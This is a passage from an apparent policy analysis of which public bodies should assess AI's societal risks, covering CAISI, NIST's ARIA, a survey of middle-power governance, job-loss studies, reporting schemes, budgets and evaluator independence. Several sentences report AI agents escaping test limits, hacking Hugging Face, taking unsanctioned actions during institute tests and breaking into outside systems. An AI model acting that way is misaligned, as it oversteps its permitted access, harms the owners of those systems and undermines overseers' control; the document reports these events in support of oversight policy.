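The United States created an AI Safety Institute shortly after the UK did, inside NIST, the agency that had tested facial recognition systems. Its early plans included standards for authenticating AI-generated content, which bears on trust in information. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a narrower list of tasks, which does not include unemployment, bias or public trust. CAISI is the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. It evaluates what the department called demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also checks foreign AI systems for security flaws and covert influence, and argues against foreign rules that the US government considers burdensome.

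The US government stopped treating misinformation as a general risk of AI but kept looking for it where a foreign state might be responsible. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called on NIST to remove references to misinformation from its general guide to managing AI risks. Two months later, CAISI tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and reported that they repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it used for comparison.

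The Action Plan assigned employment risks to agencies other than CAISI. It called on the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub with help from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and other statistical agencies. The hub would publish regular analyses and prepare for different levels of disruption. This is a sensible assignment because these agencies hold the data, and it means employment risks can be covered even if CAISI's remit is narrow. The hub's value depends on whether the agencies get the resources to do the work.

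In 2024, NIST also started a programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which sounds closer to the societal layer than CAISI's work. ARIA tests an application in three stages. Evaluators first check whether the model does what its makers say it does, and experts then try to make it break its rules. In the last stage, field testing, ordinary people use the application as they normally would, and evaluators study what happens. NIST piloted the method on simple tasks, such as planning meals and discussing television programmes without giving away the plot.

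ARIA measures more than a benchmark does because it includes the people who use a system. But it stops at what Weidinger and colleagues call the human interaction layer. Field testers could find that a claims assistant misleads some clerks, but they could not find out how many clerks their employers still needed a year later.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a leading developer

Most governments have to deal with models built by companies in other countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what such governments have put in writing. It covers the European Union and 19 countries and territories, including the UK, Japan, Brazil, India and Kenya, but not the United States or China. Including the UK is debatable, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American.

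Five researchers searched for laws, official guidance, strategies and bills that deal specifically with general-purpose AI. They found 101 such documents adopted or published by 30 July 2026, and extracted 382 provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses, and reporting serious incidents. "Systemic risk" here covers severe risks to a whole system, sector or society, so it is close in meaning to "societal-level risk".

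Of the provisions on assessing systemic risk, 46% give the duty to a public authority. This is weak evidence that many governments already accept the argument for public assessment, because the UK alone accounts for ten of these provisions, about a third, and six other jurisdictions have only one each. Many of the provisions set up risk registers, coordination centres or general monitoring. Only 11 concern the models themselves, and none requires a public authority to assess a model before its release.

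Schwab and colleagues see this as governments building the capacity to observe AI without requiring anything of its developers. The lack of requirements is a smaller weakness for societal risks, because lost jobs and declining trust appear only after release. But a body that studies these effects still needs information from developers and employers, and fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the result with a named authority.

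Only 22% of the provisions are legally binding, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. The EU and Brazil together have more than half of the total. The UK has 12, all in two laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

The documents name 144 public bodies, and about four in five existed before they received their AI mandate. Most are ministries or sector regulators, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The UK institute can test a model and publish the results but cannot make the developer change the model. It has no statutory mandate and tests only what companies choose to submit.

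Older public bodies are often more powerful than newer ones. Schwab and colleagues found that financial regulators' guidance on AI, although not law, has unusual influence because banks and insurers need the regulator's approval to stay in business. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. An expert the researchers interviewed said that Japanese companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Counting only binding laws therefore understates what some governments can get companies to do.

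But regulators that predate AI still have their old limits. Under the sector's guidelines, a Korean insurer should immediately tell the financial supervisor about an AI failure that could spread through the financial system. These guidelines do not cover the developer that supplied the model. Reporting duties designed for data breaches or suspicious payments may not apply to an AI failure that causes neither. Incident reporting also does not capture job losses when insurers replace clerks with a model that works perfectly, because nothing has failed.

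The sectors in the survey show where governments have looked for risks. Twenty-five of the 101 documents each deal with a single sector, and together they cover nine: finance, digital services, criminal law, elections, courts, children's safety, health, cybersecurity and competition. Employment is not among them. The only competition authority in the survey with a duty to assess risks is the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which committed itself in 2024 to monitoring partnerships between companies that build general-purpose models. Of all the provisions on assessing risk, 15 mention threats to democracy or manipulation of society, and only five mention concentration of power.

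Schwab and colleagues included only documents that deal with general-purpose AI, so their counts leave out ordinary laws on benefits, monopolies and the labour statistics that governments use to track unemployment. They also recorded what the documents require, not what officials do in practice. The survey is therefore better evidence of which duties governments have created specifically for AI than of everything a state could do about AI's effects.

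For societal risk, the most important finding by Schwab and colleagues is that no body is responsible for combining incident reports from different organisations. Under every reporting duty, an organisation reports only on its own model, service or institution, so nobody is responsible for detecting a harm that is visible only across several models or employers. Under one provision, a supervisor must form an overall picture of the AI used by the firms it licenses, but this covers only one sector. In the market for claims clerks, the four reports of 50 lost jobs would be filed separately, if they were filed at all.

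### Who measured the effect on jobs?

The claims clerks were a hypothetical example, but economists have tried to measure AI's effect on real workers. The mixed evidence that Bengio and colleagues described includes three studies from 2025, which used very different data.

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Many workers used chatbots and said the tools saved them time, but neither pay nor hours had changed noticeably by 2024, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. The public records were essential because a survey alone would have shown only that people liked the tools.

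Researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab used the US government's monthly survey of households to measure how quickly the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They compared that pace with the pace when computers and the internet spread through workplaces, and found no discernible disruption. They also asked AI companies to publish fuller data on how people use their products.

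A third group, led by Erik Brynjolfsson at Stanford University, used private records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to that of less exposed workers. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar fall. The group also used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, and found the decline in occupations where people mostly hand over whole tasks to AI, but not in those where they mostly use it for help.

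The Yale and Stanford findings can both be right. Suppose young workers in the most exposed jobs make up 2% of a workforce of 160 million, or 3.2 million people. If 13% of them lost their jobs and found no others, 416,000 people would be out of work, but total employment would fall by only 0.26%. A change that small is hard to detect in a national survey because employment totals change every month for other reasons. The Danish result is harder to reconcile, though Denmark has a different labour market and the study looked at workers of all ages.

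The studies agree more on the size of the change than on its cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic began to cut back around the time ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford group compared young and older workers within the same firms to remove some of these influences. No comparison of this kind can remove them all, because the first firms to adopt AI may also have been the first to stop hiring for some other reason.

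University economists did the analysis for all three estimates, and none came from an AI security institute. Public bodies contributed the Danish records and the American survey, without which two of the studies could not have been done. This supports the modest case for government, in which public bodies collect and protect the data and others may help to interpret them. It also shows how useful a developer's records can be, since only Anthropic's data let the Stanford group distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that assists them.

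By late 2026, responsibility for responding to the risks lay with several parts of government. In the UK, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, had a seat in the cabinet. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised that the government would "never leave working people to bear the cost of this change". The AI Security Institute planned to model the threat to the labour market. But the main means of keeping such a promise are unemployment benefits, training and taxes, which belong to departments with much wider duties.

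Those departments would also have to decide how much evidence to wait for. A fall in hiring among 22-year-olds causes no mass redundancies and few new benefit claims, because people who have never had a job may not qualify. A labour ministry that watched only redundancies and total unemployment could miss it for years. To notice it early, the ministry would have to track hiring by age and occupation, and decide beforehand how large a fall would make it act.

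### Levers that leave the model alone

Most of these responses have nothing to do with how a developer builds or releases a model. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call them adaptation, which means changing other parts of society to reduce the harm from a given AI capability that is available to a given set of people. They compare it to climate policy, where governments try to reduce emissions but also build defences against the warming that happens anyway.

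Bernardi and colleagues describe the path to harm in five steps. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, the use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to a wider impact. Developers, and governments that regulate them, can intervene in the first two steps. Adaptation addresses the last three. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or more costly, *defence* makes the use less likely to cause harm, and *remedy* limits the damage afterwards.

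For an election, avoidance could mean criminalising interference, so that fewer people try it. Defence could mean public awareness campaigns or tools that detect synthetic content, so that fewer voters are deceived. Remedy could mean an open investigation and, in an extreme case, a second vote. An election authority or a court can take these measures without knowing which model a forger used. Bernardi and colleagues offer them as examples, without claiming that each would work.

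The same scheme can organise the options for the claims clerks. The harmful use is an insurer's decision to replace staff with a model, the initial harm is a clerk losing their job, and the impact is the resulting loss of income.

| Lever | An example for the clerks | Who could use it | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Insurers must give long notice, or pay more, before they replace staff with AI | Legislature, labour ministry | Which employers are replacing staff, and whether AI is the reason |
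| Defence | Clerks train for other work before their jobs disappear | Training agencies, insurers | Which tasks models will soon take over, and which jobs will remain |
| Remedy | Benefits or a temporary top-up to lower wages | Labour and finance ministries | Who has lost work or pay |

The last column matters for who should assess the risk. A ministry can pay unemployment benefits without settling whether AI, higher interest rates or weak demand for insurance ended a job. It would need much better evidence to charge insurers for replacing people with AI, because the insurers would dispute the cause. Good remedies therefore reduce the assessment a government needs, while avoidance and defence increase it.

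Bernardi and colleagues give two main reasons why controls on models will not be enough. First, training a model to a given level of ability becomes cheaper with time. They cite estimates that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and another company's claim two years later to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more organisations can afford to build a capable model, governments have more developers to supervise. Second, controls also block good uses. A rule that kept claims models off the market would save the clerks' jobs, but policyholders would lose any benefit from cheaper insurance.

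This argument is easy to misuse. A developer could cite society's ability to adapt as a reason to release a dangerous model, and leave taxpayers to pay for the adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues guard against this by presenting adaptation as a complement to controls on models. They also note that compensation could in principle leave people who lose their jobs financially better off than before. But someone has to fund it, and a government whose income tax comes largely from wages would have less to spend just as more people needed help.

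Adaptation works best for societal risks where the damage builds up slowly, people can see it, and institutions exist to repair it. Unemployment largely meets these conditions. Concentration of power may not, because a company or government that gained enough power could weaken the courts, regulators and newspapers that would have to respond. Safeguards against it therefore have to be in place beforehand.

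### One central body or a coordinated set?

In the second half of 2026, the UK moved AI towards the centre of government. In July, Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced an AI Taskforce for the prime minister, chaired by the scientist Lord Vallance. In August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that a senior official, Ollie Ilott, would run it from a new office serving the prime minister and cabinet. In September, Jade Leung became both vice-chair of the AI Security Institute and the Taskforce's security adviser, according to Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to 张's *英国首相宣布设立人工智能内阁委员会* (2026), a report for the Chinese news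 agency Xinhua.

These changes gave the institute direct access to people who can act. It had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham called for international action on the same day, after speaking to the institute and to the heads of AI companies. An evaluator without legal powers can therefore have influence if the head of government listens, but it may lose that influence under a successor.

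The risks that reached the top in this way were mainly those of security and control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) set out work on cyber defence, on incidents involving AI agents, and on how organisations might report serious incidents and near misses. These problems are urgent, and the institute has the expertise for them. But near-miss reports cover specific events, so they would not pick up a gradual decline in hiring or trust. If central government focuses on sudden dangers, someone else will need to raise the slow ones.

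A single central body can use one definition of AI use in every survey, combine records from several departments, and notice that four small effects add up to a large one. It can also make good use of the few specialists a government can hire. Its main weakness is that one decision at the top can stop the whole government from looking at a risk. Kyle's decision to take bias out of the institute's focus would have had a greater effect if no other part of government had worked on it. A central body that also promotes AI, as the UK committee is meant to do, must manage the conflict between promoting AI and assessing its risks.

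Schwab and colleagues report that Taiwan, by contrast, gives the authorities for each sector a standing duty to classify AI risks in 15 domains under its 2026 risk classification framework. Officials who already understand hospitals or banks can then judge what AI might do there. But the framework is guidance, not law, and the researchers found no provision in Taiwan for evaluating general-purpose models. The sector authorities may therefore have nobody to tell them what the newest models can do.

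Coordinated public bodies can also divide a risk among themselves so that none of them sees all of it. If insurers dismiss clerks, the financial regulator may record lower costs and sounder firms, the competition authority may record cheaper insurance, and the labour ministry may record a modest rise in benefit claims. Even though each record would be accurate, someone would still have to consider the three together and ask whether the country was content with the result.

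The Financial Stability Oversight Council in the United States could be a model for combining the two. It brings together existing financial regulators, each of which keeps its own data, staff and powers. An equivalent for AI would need only a small central office. Statistical agencies would still count jobs, competition authorities would still investigate companies, and the AI security institute would tell them what new models could do. The office would combine the results and have the legal power to ask developers for missing figures.

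Such an office would also need a duty to keep a public list of which body assesses which risk. Narayan recalled in the October speech that early British laws to protect children in factories achieved little until Parliament created inspectors in 1833, starting with four for thousands of mills. Those inspectors at least knew which mills they were responsible for. If a minister narrowed an AI institute's remit today, the government would have to update the public list, either naming the body that would take over the risk or admitting that no one would.

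## Do governments have the access, skill and independence the task needs?

An office that combines evidence from many public bodies is useful only if it can get the evidence, has staff who understand it and is free to publish what they find. Critics of a larger role for governments doubt that such an office would meet any of these conditions. They add that AI's effects cross national borders, beyond which a government has little authority.

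### Access by invitation

A government can learn a lot about AI models without the legal power to demand access. Leading developers voluntarily let the UK AI Security Institute test models before release. By spring 2026, the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of DSIT, the technology department it then belonged to. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute's tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

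This arrangement broke down in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already held back its Mythos 5.1 model. An American official said the reason for the request was that the companies were American. The Trump administration changed its mind in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. It did little visible damage, but the institute had no legal right to the models and could only wait. Its voluntary access depended on a foreign government as well as on the developers.

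The British government could ask Parliament for the power to demand access, but ministers have been reluctant. Asked about such powers in July 2025, Feryal Clark, a minister in Kyle's department, said that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems where people use them. A year later, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the science committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Narayan told Reuters that the government would look at compulsory testing if it seemed useful, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. A British law could hardly force an American company to hand over a model that Washington wanted to keep at home, but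 it could make testing a condition of selling the model in Britain.

Early access also gives a government no control over what a developer releases. According to Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds said in the House of Commons that the institute's testing had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. The minister replied that a number of these cases were already illegal.

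To assess a societal risk such as clerks losing their jobs, however, economists need records of how employers use the models more than they need early access to the models. Developers have no duty to give the institute those records either.

### Who would receive which information

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme for sharing such information. Noam Kolt worked on the paper at Google DeepMind, which also employed two of the other researchers. Developers would sort what they know into three categories, and the category would determine who receives it.

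| Category | Examples | Governments | Other developers in the scheme | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and planned training; computing power and data; which tasks people use a model for, and how much | Yes | No | No |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests; accidents and near misses; signs of dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mitigations | Safeguards in the model; security; checks on staff and customers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

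Only developers that contribute information receive any from the others. This gives each a reason to join, and stops a company from learning about its rivals' accidents while hiding its own. The independent experts, who come from universities and civil society, also advise governments on what to ask for.

The first row contains much of what a study of the clerks would need. If all four developers reported how insurers used their models, a government could combine the figures without revealing any company's sales to its competitors. But the independent experts would not see those figures either, and university economists did the main studies of AI and jobs. The scheme also suits sudden dangers better than slow ones. Its detailed examples cover only cybersecurity and biosecurity, and the incidents it lists include deaths, serious injuries and damage to infrastructure, but not falling employment.

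Kolt and colleagues want any government body that receives this information to be able to keep secrets, understand the material, act on it and remain impartial. They call this combination a new "muscle" that governments will have to develop. They also suggest that different agencies might receive different information. Under that arrangement, a statistical office could receive usage figures while a security institute received evidence about weapons.

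Developers have reasons to hold back information. A report could reveal trade secrets, damage a company's reputation or help someone sue it, and a company may fear that its rivals will stay out of a reporting scheme. A duty to report test results could also discourage thorough testing. For a voluntary scheme, Kolt and colleagues suggest removing companies' names from some reports and asking each developer for a deposit, returned in stages if it takes part in good faith. In a compulsory scheme, the law could punish false reports and protect companies from liability arising from honest ones.

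That protection might have produced more candid reports under the Digital Services Act, where companies know that the European Commission can use what they report against them. But lawmakers would have to draft it narrowly, because a company should not escape responsibility for a harm by being the first to report it.

Governments therefore need a legal right to usage data to assess these risks. The access objection isn't a reason to give the work to someone else, because only a government can compel every developer to report.

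### Public budgets and private ones

The two best-known government testers differ greatly in size.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | About eight times the US figure, or roughly $80 million | $10 million |
| Proposed increases | An additional £120 million | To $20 million a year in a House bill; to $28 million in the administration's request for 2027 |
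| People | Over 100 technical staff | No permanent director in November 2026 |
| Published work | Report on trends in advanced AI; free software for testing models | No new public reports on leading models since mid-2026 |

The US centre's $10 million is part of the $55 million Congress gave NIST for AI work, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre's funding had not risen for three years. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the House bill, thought the centre would eventually need close to $100 million a year. The comparison with the UK comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

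Developers spend far more than government testers. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, mostly for research and development, which is 700 times the US centre's yearly funding and nearly 90 times the UK institute's. Governments don't have to match these sums, because testing a model costs far less than training one, but good tests are still not cheap. An AI agent with more computing power can work for longer and make more attempts, so a tester with a small budget may find a model less capable of attacks than a rich criminal would. The UK institute warned that low-budget tests can understate the danger of cyberattacks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

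Specialists are also hard to hire. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that people with the necessary skills could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for limited "tours of duty". The UK's AI Security Institute pays less than companies do but has still attracted good people, and says its staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They bring knowledge that civil service training could not provide, though some may hope to return to the industry. Even skilled testers can have trouble containing the systems they test. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions during its tests.

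Some public work also relies on gifts from developers. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a public laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which is more than the additional money for the AI Security Institute. The Treasury called this support a vote of confidence in the UK, but it also leaves a public laboratory dependent on companies whose products the government has to assess.

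Studying societal effects requires different skills from testing models, and governments already have them. Research on employment requires economists, statisticians and good records, but little of the computing power that makes model tests expensive. The same Treasury package includes £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs and industry, about as much as the US centre's whole budget.

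Existing statistics will not be enough, however. Suppose a statistical office surveys 60,000 workers in a country with 30 million, of whom 100,000 are claims clerks. The survey will include about 200 clerks. If AI eliminates 4% of the clerks' jobs, the next survey will include about 192, but chance alone could easily change the number by 20. To detect the loss, the office would need payroll or tax records that list every worker's occupation.

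Public statistics also deteriorate if governments neglect them. In spring 2020, the UK's Office for National Statistics published the first results of a new Covid-19 infection survey within weeks of starting it. In October 2023, it suspended the usual figures from its Labour Force Survey because too few people were answering. Lack of capacity is a strong reason not to rely on some governments today, but money and a few years of preparation could fix most of the problem.

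### How late the evidence would come

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Danish, Yale and Stanford studies of its effects on work came out about two and a half to three years later. By then, developers had replaced the original model several times.

Part of such a delay has nothing to do with government. Suppose insurers take six months to start using a new model, then stop replacing clerks who leave, so that employment falls noticeably after another six months. Nobody can measure the fall in the first year because it hasn't happened yet. If a statistical office surveys clerks once a year and takes three months to publish the results, the evidence will appear between 15 and 27 months after the model's release. If the office instead used monthly payroll records that took a month to process, the evidence would appear after 13 or 14 months. Better public statistics could shorten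 the delay by up to about a year, but the first 12 months would remain.

Developers would see within days that insurers were using a new model more. A government that received usage figures every month could start interviewing insurers and clerks long before job losses appeared in employment records.

Public budgets are also slow to change. In June 2026, Congress was still debating NIST's budget for 2027 while the agency was starting on its request for fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). An agency that notices a new danger just after sending in its request may therefore wait more than a year for money to study it, unless it has a reserve or can move staff from other work.

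Because of these delays, officials assessing unemployment must collect figures on hiring, pay and AI use before the harm begins, so they can compare them with later figures. Slowness is a more serious objection for irreversible harms, such as a lasting concentration of power. Someone would have to decide on precautions against these harms from forecasts and early signs, and the evidence would not arrive any sooner if developers did the assessment instead.

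### Growth and silence

Governments also have reasons to prefer good news about AI. In the budget request that Gates and Szakal describe, NIST proposed to expand its AI centre to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and strengthen America's "technological and marketplace dominance". The same request covered tests for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological threats, so the centre would be testing products it was also supposed to promote.

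The American centre has since become less open. In June 2026, the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. According to ABC News, the centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. By autumn, the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three of the centre's senior staff would move there.

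Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could change or tone down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. None of these reports shows that anyone has altered a finding, and security can be a good reason to keep details of a model's abilities secret. But when a centre stops publishing, outsiders can no longer tell whether it is withholding findings to protect the public or to protect the government.

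British institutions have had milder problems. A parliamentary committee asked the AI Security Institute for a meeting to gather evidence for an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that the institute left the request unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs would be away. This may just have been poor organisation, but an institute that studies threats to the labour market should be easy for Parliament to question.

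In the letter about AI safety, the chair of the science committee also said there was a clear conflict of interest at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body. Its head had accepted a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on at the agency. The agency's main job is to fund research, not to assess AI's risks, but the case shows how closely public and private AI expertise can overlap.

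None of this makes developers more impartial. A developer has a fairly constant interest in good news, whereas the interests of different parts of a government vary. An industry ministry may hope that insurers will adopt AI quickly, while the ministry that pays unemployment benefits has reason to count the clerks who lose their jobs. Political interference is therefore a good argument against giving the whole task to one office under one minister, but a weaker argument against public assessment in general.

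### When the state is the source of the risk

The objection is much stronger when the government itself may cause the harm. A ministry that uses AI to watch political opponents has no incentive to measure how this affects political freedom. An army may have good military reasons to keep its use of AI secret, but secrecy can also hide mistakes. If the risk is that power becomes concentrated in the government, its own officials are poorly placed to say when it has gained too much control over its citizens.

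Governments can misuse AI themselves, though other public bodies, journalists and lawyers may hold them to account. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. It used a self-learning model, among other methods, to choose which applications to check. Lawyers, journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal, a parliamentary inquiry condemned it, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of personal data.

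Other parts of the Dutch state helped correct the tax authority, but only after years of damage, and largely because people outside the government kept asking questions. For risks of this kind, the objection defeats the case for assessment by ministers and their agencies. Courts, legislatures, independent authorities, the press and researchers can still do part of the work. Developers are not an obvious replacement, because a company that sells AI to a police force or an army has its own reason to keep quiet about the risks.

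### Beyond the border

Suppose a quarter of the clerks who handle British insurance claims work in India. If their employers replace them with an American model, British employment statistics will not change. Indian officials may notice the job losses, but they cannot easily demand records from a British insurer or an American developer. Each government sees only part of what happened, while the developer may see how its model is used in both countries. This gives developers an advantage, and is a reason for them to give each government comparable figures.

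A government can still assess how AI affects its own people, wherever the model comes from, and it can respond at home by paying benefits or setting rules for local employers. It has much less power over a propaganda campaign from abroad. It may also have little interest in studying how its own country's companies gain power over foreign markets.

Some cooperation already exists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with organisations like the UK institute, and several of these use Inspect, the institute's free testing software. But these organisations mainly compare models, and comparing effects on society requires common definitions. Countries agreed on a standard definition of unemployment through the International Labour Organization so that researchers could compare the figures. They could also agree on what counts as a firm that uses AI, or as a worker whom AI has replaced.

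Public health offers a rule for urgent cases. After China was slow to report the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, countries revised the International Health Regulations to require governments to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. Governments sometimes fail to comply, but the WHO may also use reports from other sources and ask the government to confirm them, so a silent government doesn't control all the information. The problem of borders is therefore a reason to add international work to national assessment rather than abandon national assessment.

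### Protecting the findings

The most direct protection against interference is a law that defines what an assessor must study and limits ministers' power over it. The UK AI Security Institute has no such law, so a minister could narrow its focus by letter. A 2007 Act made the UK Statistics Authority independent of ministers and answerable to Parliament. Obernolte's bill would establish the American centre in law, which would make it harder to abolish but would not by itself make it independent.

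Even a fixed term set by law offers limited protection. The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but the president can end it early. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after the bureau reported weak hiring and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by 258,000 jobs. Trump said the figures were rigged but gave no evidence. The bureau went on publishing because career staff produce its figures using published methods and a set timetable. A body that measures AI's effects on jobs could protect its work in a similar way by announcing its methods and publication dates in advance.

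Keeping ministers from seeing results early would also help, because they would have less chance to delay bad results or prepare a misleading account of them. The UK's Office for National Statistics ended early access to its figures in 2017, so ministers now normally learn them when everyone else does.

A duty to publish would be easier to apply to societal risks than to weapons, because a count of lost clerical jobs contains no dangerous information, while a full report on how a model helps to make a virus could. The law could therefore require publication by default and make officials explain any exception to a parliamentary committee. Such a rule would not have forced the American centre to reveal every test, but officials would have had to tell someone outside the administration why the reports stopped.

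Legislatures also employ auditors who can check the work. The Government Accountability Office works for the US Congress, and its head serves a 15-year term, longer than any president can. The UK's National Audit Office reports to Parliament. These auditors could examine whether a ministry had studied the risks assigned to it, whether it had spent the money as intended and whether it had ignored its own findings. They would need good access to officials and records, though, and they usually review work after it is done.

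The last safeguard is to have several bodies assess the same risk separately. From 2007, Argentina's government interfered with its official inflation figures. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarkets' websites and found inflation nearly three times the official rate. When the government fined private economists for publishing their own estimates, opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, published the average of those estimates. The official figures stayed wrong for years, but Argentines could compare them with independent estimates.

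Cavallo needed only prices that any shopper could see, but developers' records of how insurers use AI are private, so separate assessments would be possible only if developers sent the same usage totals to several recipients, such as a statistical office, a parliamentary auditor and approved university researchers. This would significantly change Kolt and colleagues' scheme, in which only governments receive these figures. Separate assessments would also cost more, and politicians could pick whichever result suited them, but a single ministry could no longer suppress an unwelcome result.

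All these safeguards depend on courts, legislatures and newspapers that can resist a government. Where leaders can close the statistical office and jail its critics, the case for government assessment fails for any finding the leaders would rather hide.

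## Could independent evaluators do the work instead?

Developers benefit from favourable findings about their products, and governments may lack the access to assess those products or the freedom to report what they find. Some people would therefore give the work to outside bodies, such as non-profit testing groups, universities and auditing firms, with accreditation to prove their competence. They expect these bodies to be more independent than developers, and quicker and better paid than civil servants. If there were several such bodies, a minister could not end the work with a single decision. A survey by Reuel and colleagues also found that outsiders' published evaluations of social impact were far more detailed than developers' own.

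Outside evaluation of AI grew quickly in 2026. In September, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators in their laboratories with privileges like those of employees, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that the expansion raised questions about the state of the science and evaluators' independence. A year earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) had described the checking of AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

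### Who should design a test?

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares four arrangements for who designs the evaluations of a model. Before anyone runs an evaluation, its designer decides which danger to look for, turns it into a question that a test can answer, writes the tasks and sets the scoring.

| Who designs the test | Advantages | Drawbacks |
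|---|---|---|
| An AI security institute | Independence; secure handling of information; access to classified material | Expensive; does little to help outside evaluators develop |
| An institute with experts it hires | Specialist knowledge; easier oversight; access to classified material | Expensive; takes effort to coordinate |
| Third parties with grants from an institute or a company | Freedom to experiment; several groups can repeat each other's work | Less quality control and public accountability |
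| The developer | Expertise; low cost | Conflict of interest; weaker oversight |

Thurnherr and colleagues say they have nine criteria for choosing between these arrangements, but they list only eight. Four depend on the risk: how much specialist knowledge it requires, how sensitive the information is, how urgent the test is, and whether the designer has good reason to want the harm prevented. The other four depend on the method: how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily a public body could check someone else's test.

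The sorting process first rules out every organisation that could not do the work, for example because it lacks the skill, money, security clearance or access. It then compares the remaining organisations on how quickly they could do the work and whether they are independent enough given the seriousness of the risk. A developer can be suitable despite its conflict of interest if a public body would soon notice that a test did not work.

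### Weapons uplift and public trust

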